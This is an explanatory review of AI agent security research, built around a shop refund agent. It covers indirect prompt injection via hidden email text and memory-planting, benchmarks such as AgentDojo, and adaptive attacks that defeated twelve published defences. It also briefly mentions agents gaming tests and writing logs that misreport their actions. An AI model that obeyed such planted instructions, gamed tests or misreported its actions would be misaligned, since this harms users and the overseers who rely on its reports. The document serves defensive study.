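# Security gaps in AI agent research: benchmarks, records of behaviour and verifiable assurance

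## What it takes to secure an agent and to show that it is secure

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by calling software tools in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to act on, an agent sends emails, edits files or pays out money itself, often with the credentials of the person or company it works for. Agent security aims to prevent such systems from doing harm, whether someone tricked them or they went wrong on their own. The field is young and has no agreed benchmarks for comparing agents, no common record of what agents do once they are running, and few guarantees that an outsider could check.

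Definitions of "agent" differ in their details. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, prefer to describe a compound system of connected parts, some probabilistic and some ordinary code, because security analysts can then study each part and each connection. They concede that it is hard to say where the agent stops and its environment starts. This matters because most attacks come from the environment.

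### One agent, step by step

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle its customer email. The agent can read messages, look up orders and issue refunds, and the shop's one rule about money is that a human must approve refunds above $50. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as an example of the constraints that commercial software has to respect.

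The shop sets the goal of answering today's inbox. The scaffolding, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, assembles a text containing the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model continues that text with a tool call, a request to run an outside function, which in this case fetches the next email. The scaffolding runs the function and appends the result, an email in which a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken. The model runs again on the longer text and generates a call to look up the order. The lookup confirms the order, the scaffolding appends the result, and the model generates a call to refund $38. The model then runs once more to write a polite reply, and the loop moves on to the next email.

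Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t).$$

The action $a_t$ is the tool call or message at step $t$, and $f$ is the language model. The model's inputs are the prompt $p$ that started the task, the trajectory $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ (every earlier action with its result) and the memory $M_t$ that persists from earlier sessions. The tilde means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can yield a different action on a second run. An attacker might be able to insert text into any of the inputs to the right of the bar. The customer's email, for example, is part of the trajectory, and a false note planted in memory could still affect refunds next week.

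The model only emits text, and other software acts on that text, for example by making a payment from a bank account. Ordinary code can therefore intercept the model's request before the payment goes through.

### Why an email can give orders

Suppose the kettle email carries an extra line, in white letters on a white background, stating that a manager has approved a $400 refund on this order and that the support system should issue it now. The model receives the shop's real instructions and this forged one in the same stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is a problem because a language model has no separate categories for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it.

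Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described it when most people still assumed that an attacker would be the person typing the prompt. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to leave text where the system will pick it up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, also uses the term agent hijacking and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where the instructions can be hidden.

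Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can wrap the email in delimiters or label it as untrusted, which makes the attack less likely to work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends such measures as good engineering practice but says they do not form a hard security boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the sense that SQL injection could.

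Forbidding an agent from following any instruction it finds in an email would stop it from doing part of its job. A customer who writes "please refund the card ending 4417" has put an instruction in an untrusted message, and the agent is supposed to follow it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make the general point with tool documentation, which would be useless if it didn't change an agent's behaviour. They distinguish a useful instruction from an attack by where it came from and how far it changes the task.

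Siu and colleagues consider an action secure only if four conditions hold: the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, the instruction behind it came from an authenticated source, and no information crosses a boundary it should not cross. The $400 refund fails the third condition because the "approval" came from the customer. Checking these conditions requires knowing which piece of text caused the model to act, and nobody can simply read that off a neural network. Siu and colleagues model this missing knowledge as an idealised function and leave open how well anyone can build it.

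### The confused deputy

The refund agent has the shop's authority to pay, and strangers supply the details of each payment. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a "nearly true" story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A timesharing company ran a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler kept usage statistics there, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

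A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user, with no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both designates a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

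Hardy's diagnosis applies to agents almost unchanged, but his cure carries over less well, because his compiler had a record of which file name came from the user, and a language model keeps no reliable record of where its input came from. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused agent can do. The article also passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds, because customers have no right to issue them. Someone or something other than the model, such as a clerk or a few lines of code, has to hold the authority to pay. Chains of agents add further deputies, a concern that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the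 AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST.

### Attacks and accidents

The shop can also lose $400 without an attacker. The model might misplace a decimal point, confuse two orders, or issue generous refunds because someone gave it a target for closing complaints quickly. NIST includes this kind of failure in its request for evidence, alongside hostile inputs and deliberately planted backdoors, because an uncompromised model may still do damage by following the wording of its objective but not the intent. The request leaves out the separate subject of using agents to break into other people's systems.

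Hong and colleagues make the usual distinction between security requirements, which must hold against an adversary, and safety requirements, which guard against accidents. They observe that the $50 rule is both, since its wording is the same whether fraud or an arithmetic error causes the breach.

But accidents and attacks call for different evidence. If the agent wrongly refunds one order in ten thousand by accident, the shop can estimate that rate from ordinary traffic and budget for it. An attacker, by contrast, looks for inputs that make the agent fail. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a fraudster who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), and can then reuse whatever worked. Christodorescu and colleagues object to trained-in caution on similar grounds, arguing that teaching a model never to do something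 gives a statistical assurance that depends on the inputs it receives.

### What the shop would need to know

A benchmark is meant to test whether the agent would break the $50 rule under attack. It is a shared set of test tasks with a scoring method, so that different people can test different agents and compare the results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the basic unit of a hijacking benchmark as a legitimate user task paired with a malicious injection task planted in the data. For the shop, the user task would be the kettle complaint and the injection task would be an unapproved refund of $400. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.

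To tell whether the agent has already broken the rule, the shop needs telemetry, the records a running system emits about what it does. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open standard for such records, defines observability as being able to understand a system from outside, including why something is happening. A log line reading "refund issued, $400" is telemetry, but it isn't enough for observability because it doesn't show whether a manager approved the payment or which email prompted it. To find out, the shop needs a trace, the linked record of one run with every model call, tool call and result in order, and a record of the approval. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need a few tries and the failures may show up first.

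An insurer, auditor or payment company wants to be shown that the agent *cannot* make an unapproved refund above $50. NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance is verifiable when an outsider can examine those grounds without taking the shop's word for them. For example, the shop might put a check in ordinary code between the model and the payment system that refuses any refund above $50 without a recorded approval. Hong and colleagues call this a symbolic guardrail. The outsider can read the code, but also needs evidence that the shop is running it and that the agent has no other way to pay out money.

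### The rule and the attacker

An agent can't be secured, or shown to be secure, until someone has written its rules precisely. Hong and colleagues call a requirement verifiable if one can decide, from the policy and the agent's actions, whether the agent kept it. "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", an instruction they found in an existing benchmark, fails this test because nothing defines "unsafe". The $50 rule is much more precise, but it still leaves unclear whether ten $45 refunds on the same order are allowed, whether a $60 voucher counts as a refund, and whether a manager's "fine by me" in a chat window counts as approval. A benchmark author has to settle these points to score a run, and an engineer has to settle them to know what to log. Putting the rule in code does not correct it, because the code will enforce whichever version it contains, even a bad one.

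Rules are harder to write for a general-purpose assistant than for a shop, because the assistant's users set a new task every few minutes and, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the right permissions change with each task. A request to comment on a particular issue in a software project implies access to that issue's comment box and to nothing else in the user's account, and some system has to infer this from a single sentence.

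Securing an agent also requires a written threat model that states what the attacker controls, knows and wants. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers by position (an outsider who can only plant content, a user with limited access, or a supplier of components), knowledge of the system, and goal. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), for example, the attacker reaches the agent only through messages, files, websites and add-on skills, knows the agent's source code and default settings, and has no access to the machine it runs on.

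The shop might assume that its attacker is a fraudster who can send any email, knows about the $50 limit and cannot log in as staff. If the attacker is instead a dishonest employee with access to the approval queue and the log server, the benchmark result no longer applies, because it was obtained with hostile emails. The logs may no longer be trustworthy, and the check in the code will accept a forged approval even when it works as designed. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, is unusually clear about how its security depends on such assumptions. Its stated guarantee is that no action reaches a tool unless it satisfies the configured policy, provided that attackers cannot forge signatures or bypass the tool interface. It offers no protection against a policy that allows too much.

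Even with the rule and the attacker fixed, success in one area doesn't settle the others. Suppose the agent handles 500 hostile test emails without making a bad refund. If those emails were a random sample of everything a fraudster might send, the true failure rate would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But nobody can draw such a sample, because the next fraudster will write something new. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that a capable agent may also find it easier to exploit the test than to solve it. Excellent telemetry would let the shop reconstruct the $400 theft in detail, but only after the money was gone. A year of clean traces might mean that the agent is robust, or that no one has attacked it yet. Nichols and colleagues caution that logs written by the agent itself may not match the actions it took.

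The coded check comes closest to settling whether the agent is secure, but it covers only one rule. It would not stop repeated fraudulent $49 refunds or keep the agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger. Unless someone also records the requests it refuses, the shop would not learn that anyone had tried to break the rule.

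## Literature reviews: what existing benchmarks test and leave out

Before building its own test of the refund agent, the shop might look for an existing benchmark. Researchers have published so many since 2023 that others have begun to review them by collecting the papers, sorting them into categories and counting how many fall into each. The most useful of these counts for the shop comes from Hong and colleagues, who looked at whether each benchmark states the rule it tests.

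### Eighty benchmarks and their rules

The review's search covered papers posted between January 2022 and March 2026 on arXiv, the preprint server where most papers on AI agents first appear. Its keyword filter was based on 15 benchmarks the researchers already knew. Among other criteria, a title had to contain a string such as "bench" or "eval", and the title or abstract had to mention "agent" and a word such as "security", "privacy" or "attack". The filter returned 553 papers. Many concerned robotics or reinforcement learning, where "agent" and "policy" mean something else, and excluding those left 413.

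A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then labelled the 413 titles and abstracts, and the team dropped the 112 papers that it marked as not proposing a benchmark. One author labelled a random 100 by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for agreement by chance) of 0.88. The team inspected the remaining 301 papers by hand and removed 11 that proposed no benchmark, 135 that did not test tool-calling agents and 52 that did not test security or safety. They removed another 23 that were out of scope for other reasons, such as testing how well an agent does security work rather than how secure it is, which left 80 papers.

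For each benchmark, the team looked for a policy, meaning the security and safety requirements the benchmark specifies, and sorted it by whether those requirements were verifiable and how widely they applied. The last column below applies their categories to the refund rule.

| Category | What the benchmark states | Benchmarks | The refund rule in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing about security or safety | 49 (61%) | None, but the answer key marks a $400 refund as a failure |
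| Goal-setting | A goal whose key terms stay undefined | 19 (24%) | "Do not issue inappropriate refunds" |
| Verifiable rule | A checkable rule for all of the agent's work | 5 (6%) | "Refund more than $50 only if staff have recorded an approval for that order" |
| Task-specific | A checkable rule for one task | 2 (3%) | "In the kettle task, ask a manager before refunding more than $38" |
| Unclear | Too little information to classify | 5 (6%) | |

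The main result is that 85% of the benchmarks, those in the first two rows, state no verifiable requirement. Suppose the agent refunds $60 without approval, $38 for the kettle and $22 for return postage. With no policy, the score depends on what the benchmark's author had in mind when writing the answer key. With a policy that relies on the word "inappropriate", two careful graders could disagree. Under the verifiable rule, the refund is a breach that a few lines of code could detect in the trace. The refund also breaks the task-specific rule, but that rule doesn't apply to the next email, which is about a toaster.

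Benchmarks without a policy rely on the agent's common sense, but they differ in what they count as common sense. Hong and colleagues note that on privacy, MobileSafetyBench requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to judge for itself whether the social setting makes sharing suitable. The missing rule is also hard to infer from a benchmark's answer key. When the team tried to do this for a later part of their work, they found that one task in CRMArenaPro, a customer-records benchmark, requires the agent to refuse a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation, while another requires it to answer almost the same question.

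All five benchmarks with verifiable rules test agents that do one narrow job, and four of them are about customer service. Among the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, none has verifiable rules and one has task-specific rules.

The 85% is easy to over-interpret, because a benchmark without a policy can still score its attacks exactly. A program can check, for example, whether $400 left the account. Such a benchmark lacks a rule that the developer could have enforced beforehand, or that would decide cases the test doesn't cover. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the categories also involve judgement, because verifiability is a matter of degree. Their search may have missed papers as well. When they sampled 100 papers from each of six large AI conferences in 2025, they found only 71% to 78% on arXiv under the exact title, though many of the rest were there under a slightly different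 one. They then followed citations to 61 further candidates and found no new benchmark with verifiable rules, so the small number in that row is probably about right.

### Memory, teams of agents and real tools

A good rule is of limited use if the benchmark leaves out the attacks that would break it. For example, a fraudster might send an agent two emails. The first asks it to note that this customer's refunds are pre-approved, and the second, a month later, requests a $400 refund. A benchmark that wipes the agent's memory between tasks cannot test for this attack.

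*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers, including 86 on threats to agents. Of these, 25 measure vulnerabilities without introducing a new attack. Fourteen of the 25 test attacks that arrive in a tool's response, nine test attacks in the user's own request, one tests persistent memory, and none tests messages between agents. The survey also lists limitations of the evaluations, including simulated tools in nine papers and single-turn tests in six. Simulation can hide failures, as shown by the RAS-Eval benchmark, which exposed 32 kinds of failure with real tools and 16 with simulated ones.

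Kexin Chu reached a similar result in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which places 116 papers on a grid of seven layers by four time spans. From bottom to top, the layers are the model itself, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the supply of add-ons, and governance. The time spans classify attacks by when they do harm: immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or after a delay not limited by any session, as with a backdoor hidden in the model's weights. Some papers belong in several squares, so there are 144 placements. Chu found nine placements in the six squares that combine the top three layers with the two longest time spans, whereas an even spread across all 28 squares would put about 31 there.

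That corner would probably look even emptier under a neutral search, since Chu waived the usual citation requirement for 26 recent papers because they addressed thinly covered areas. Chu adds that the neglected attacks are also the most severe, which may be true, but the counts alone don't support it because the grid records layer and timing, not harm. None of the ten benchmarks Chu examined tests an attack that crosses sessions.

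Most published evaluations also leave out false alarms, according to Chu. A filter that stops 95% of attacks is much less useful if it also stops 40% of legitimate actions. In a shop that receives a thousand legitimate emails a day, it would leave 400 customers without an answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, checked ten benchmarks against eight measures that they thought a production system needs, and found that none of the benchmarks included six of them. The missing measures include the time to recover from a compromise, the time to revoke the agent's access, and whether each action carries a record of its source. It is a little harsh to fault a benchmark for missing a measure that the reviewers devised, and Chen and colleagues concede that some of these gaps have deeper causes. For instance, nobody can measure whether an agent exceeded its declared permissions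 until there is a standard way to declare them.

### One name for many rates

Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of the 86 threat papers report an attack success rate or a similar measure as their main result. Comparing these numbers across papers would usually be a mistake.

Suppose someone sends the refund agent 100 hostile emails, each asking for $400. The agent never opens 40 of them. It reads the other 60, and in 30 cases it calls the refund tool. Eighteen of those calls fail because the email gave a wrong order number, and 12 pay out. One benchmark divides payouts by emails sent and reports an attack success rate of 12%. Another divides attempted refunds by emails read and reports 50%. Both rates are correct, but a buyer who saw only the percentages would think the second came from a different agent that was about four times worse, when both describe the same test of the same agent.

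Published studies differ in these ways. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building injection benchmarks out of ordinary agent benchmarks, reports both a net rate, which counts every attack in the denominator, and an effective rate, which leaves out attacks that never reached the agent. In the example, these are 12% and 20%. The choice of which events to count in the numerator matters at least as much. For WASP, a benchmark of web agents, Shahriar and colleagues cite a rate of up to 85.7% at an intermediate stage of the attack and 16.7% for attacks carried through to the end. They also found two studies that both report 84.30% but count different events, one averaging over 13 models and the other over three kinds of application.

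An agent's actions vary from run to run, so an attack's reported success rate also depends on how many runs are made and how many must succeed. If a hostile email works 30% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in three runs is 66% ($1 - 0.7^3$), and the chance that it works all three times is under 3%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examined this for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and found that the reported rate can fall sharply as the number of runs used to confirm a success rises from one to ten, even though the attack itself is no weaker.

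Attack success rates can also vary with the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo, a widely used injection benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with a fixed malicious target and one try, but 32.4% of the time when they had three tries and aimed for a wrong outcome close to the user's real task. Either figure could be reported as the model's attack success rate on AgentDojo.

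Benchmarks that give different raw rates might still rank models in the same order, which would be enough for a shop that only needs to know which of two models is safer. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and near 0 when there is no agreement. They obtained 0.10, which is no sign of agreement, since four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average. But the four benchmarks covered three different risks: obeying harmful requests, falling for hidden instructions, and breaking constraints to reach a goal. A model that is good at refusing criminals may not be good at ignoring forged emails. The result is therefore strong evidence against a single safety ranking, but much weaker evidence that two tests of the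 *same* risk would disagree.

### Proposed common metrics

One remedy is to agree on a set of measures. The survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026; SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge") proposes eight, most of which researchers could compute from an agent's traces.

| Metric | Definition | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of test scenarios with a policy violation | Test emails that produce an unapproved refund above $50 |
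| Policy adherence rate | Share of all actions that comply with policy | Lookups, replies and refunds that break no rule |
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions outside the agent's assigned role | An attempt to change a staff password |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from untrusted input to a privileged action | Email to model to payment: two steps |
| Retrieval risk score | Average risk of the retrieved documents, weighted by the agent's reliance on each | A reply based mainly on an unknown website |
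| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident to its containment | From the first bad refund to switching the agent off |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable deployments have a fix | Half of all shops with the same flaw have updated |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected monetary loss over a fixed period under a given attack | The bill for emails that send the agent round in circles |

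The first two look interchangeable. For a set of scenarios $S$ and a set of executed actions $A$, they are

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} 1\{\text{violation in } s\}, \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} 1\{a \text{ complies}\},$$

where $1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the agent handles 100 hostile emails with five actions each, and makes one bad refund in ten of them, its unsafe action rate is 10% and its policy adherence rate is 98%. Harmless lookups dilute the second number, so a vendor with a talkative agent would prefer to publish that one.

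Both formulas require someone to decide what counts as a violation, so the problem of missing rules remains. Privilege-escalation distance also counts every step equally by default, so a weak spam filter adds as much distance as a check in code that no email can bypass.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also set out how to run the tests. Testers should repeat each case, reset the agent's state between trials and report confidence intervals. The system under test should never grade itself, and if a model does the grading, people should check a sample of 10% to 20%. Reports should include the agent's version, settings, policies and tools so that others can repeat the work. The paper gives 100 trials per type of attack as an example, and suggests blocking a software release if the unsafe action rate for any type rises by more than two percentage points. But with only 100 trials, an unchanged agent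 whose true unsafe action rate is 10% would fail that comparison more than a quarter of the time by chance.

The reporting rules in the other surveys are more modest and probably easier to adopt. Shahriar and colleagues ask for three things: the denominator and success condition of every rate, with the end-to-end rate alongside any intermediate one; a measure of how well the agent still does its job under the same attack; and the cost in tokens and delay. Only 19 of the 66 papers with a headline success rate give that measure of usefulness. Chu's five recommendations are to

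- test with attackers who adapt to the defence as well as with those who ignore it;
- put at least five session changes between planting and triggering a cross-session attack;
- report false alarms;
- use a mixture of model families when testing groups of agents;
- describe every attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence.

The denominator and the false alarms would be the most valuable additions for the shop. Reporting them would take almost no extra work, because anyone who has run the test with ordinary emails mixed in already has the numbers.

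### How far the counts reach

What a literature review finds depends on which papers it includes. Shahriar and colleagues found no benchmark paper that tests messages between agents. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of multi-agent systems, collected 197 works and found 44 whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of such systems. Its later date and broader criteria may each explain some of the difference. Either way, finding no such benchmark papers in the earlier review was not enough to conclude that nobody tests this. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) also found mostly single-agent evidence, in 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks, but they state that this describes their selection and does not establish a gap in the whole field. They included only attack studies with public code, data or prompts.

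The results also depend on how each review categorises benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) is on both Chu's list of ten benchmarks and Chen and colleagues' list. Chen and colleagues gave it partial credit for testing whether contaminated memory persists across sessions, while Chu gave it none. Chu's ten also include HarmBench, which has no tool use, and AgentBench, which has no attacks, so "none of ten" covers only about eight relevant benchmarks. A single author did all of Chu's coding, and Chu claims precision only to within one paper per square.

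Reviews of the same field also draw on very different sets of sources. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 works on attacks and defences from 2023 to October 2025, and includes company white papers and public records of software flaws. Chu's search left out most vendor advisories, red-team reports and hacker conference talks, where practitioners often publish first. Chen and colleagues kept 50 papers, of which 37 were preprints and only one reported direct experience of deployment.

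These searches could not find tests that companies ran but did not publish. For example, an AI developer may well attack its own agents' memory every week. The counts are therefore evidence of what outsiders can use and compare, which is what the shop cares about, but poor evidence of how much testing goes on.

### Whether variety is a fault

One could argue that this variety is healthy. The field is a few years old, and attackers keep inventing new methods. A standard benchmark agreed in 2024 would probably have left out most of what now seems important, and developers would have spent two years improving their scores on it. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks direct progress as well as measure it, which is a reason to choose a standard one slowly. Their preference for verifiable rules could also steer research towards narrow agents, whose rules are easy to write, and away from the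 general assistants that many people use. The rankings that Li, Fung and colleagues compared suggest that a buyer would learn more from several different tests than from one.

This is a good defence of having many *kinds* of test, but a less convincing defence of the present situation. Shahriar and colleagues count 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, of which 93 appear in exactly one paper. If a test is used only once, nobody learns whether its result holds up, and a developer who wants to compare two defences has to run both again. Only four of the 31 that appear in more than one paper were made specifically for agent security. Researchers can also try new attacks and still use common denominators. A benchmark for shops and a benchmark for web browsers can have no task in common and still both report how many attacks were sent, how many the agent read and how many succeeded.

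## Controlled attack experiments: fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Most attack success rates come from the same kind of experiment. Researchers build a simulated office or bank, give an agent a job in it, plant hostile text where the agent will read it, and count how often the agent does what the text asks. The experiments differ most in where the hostile text comes from. A fixed attack set is written in advance and reused unchanged on every system, while an adaptive attack is developed against the particular model or defence under test. An agent can resist almost every attack in a fixed set and still fail nearly every time against an adaptive attacker.

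### Inside AgentDojo

The best-known fixed test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), although its designers did not want it to be fixed. It has four simulated environments: an office with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill saved as a file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks give 144 test cases. The first version had 629 test cases across the four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to more than 900.

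The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email. An attack is a small function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text to fill the placeholders. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps the designers put the placeholders where the agent will look. The agent then carries out the user's request using simulated tools that read and change a stored state, including the inbox and the bank balance. When it stops, one short program checks the state to see whether the agent did the user's job, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

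They report three rates:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's job, without harmful side effects, despite the planted text;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two rates, since an agent that refused every request would have a rate of zero. Similarly, in the 2024 results, less capable models tended to be harder to hijack, probably because they failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

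In 2024, every model solved fewer than 66% of this benchmark's tasks, even without an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Simple defences looked promising. For example, the rate fell to 7.5% when the agent had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted data. These results are now out of date. By 2026, a single attack with a fixed target succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 1% of the time on the same benchmark.

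Debenedetti and colleagues expected their attacks to become outdated. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any specific attack, and they intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks.

### The same model at 11% and 81%

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was then among the most resistant to attack on AgentDojo, and the strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11% of the time.

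Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office environment's user tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adapted to them. Someone who wants to defraud the refund agent may therefore not need to know much about the shop, because practice on the underlying model could be enough.

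The 81% depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model, but the test leaves little doubt that 11% was a bad estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

CAISI also repeated attacks. Across five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% after 25 tries. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would be practically 100%, because the probability of 25 failures in a row would be under one in a billion. The average must therefore mix cases that nearly always work with cases that nearly never do. A shop cannot calculate its risk from a persistent attacker using only an average, so a tester has to repeat each case and count the successes.

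The average also did not show which goals succeeded. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. The large theft of data succeeded much less often but would be far more damaging than the harmless email, yet the average gave both goals equal weight.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

CAISI attacked a model with no added protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

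Their attacks follow a loop in which the attacker generates candidate texts, scores them by how the system responds, and uses the most promising ones to generate the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways. A gradient method used the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording. A reinforcement-learning method trained a second language model to write attacks, and a search method had a language model modify the best attempts so far. The fourth method used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to succeed.

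| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers that stress the real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
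| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for changed behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed every time; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Debenedetti and colleagues predicted in 2024 that Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, would probably not withstand an adaptive attack.

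MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as caused by the planted text. The search attack evaded this check by finding texts that triggered the malicious call only in the run with the user's actual request. It found many of them without any information about how MELON works.

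On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search method succeeded in 69% of cases. At least one of the many human participants succeeded in every case, though a typical participant would have succeeded much less often.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't show that it is better than Model Armor. Real attackers might also have less computing power and less feedback than the attackers in these tests. Those attacking a detector could see its confidence score after each attempt, whereas a fraudster writing to the shop would see at most whether the refund arrived.

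This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but I still wouldn't expect many of the defences to work. The human participants succeeded with limited feedback. An attacker can also practise in private by renting the same model and installing the same open-source detector, so the first hostile email the shop receives may already have been refined against both.

The more important limit is that all twelve defences depend on a model reacting correctly to text the attacker wrote. Nasr and colleagues did not test a check in ordinary code that refuses large refunds without approval, and their results give no reason to think better wording would get past such a check.

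Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with automated jailbreaks covering 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise themselves over several rounds. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injected emails, so this is supporting evidence rather than a replication. GPT-5.6 Sol provides closer evidence, because it did much worse on AgentDojo once attackers had more tries and a better-chosen goal.

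### The laboratories' own scores

AI developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany the release of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is unusually detailed about prompt injection. Its tests vary in setting, source of attacks and number of tries. The security company Gray Swan supplies two of the sources: a collection of attacks from its public competitions, and Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas.

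| Setting | Source of the attacks | Tries per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
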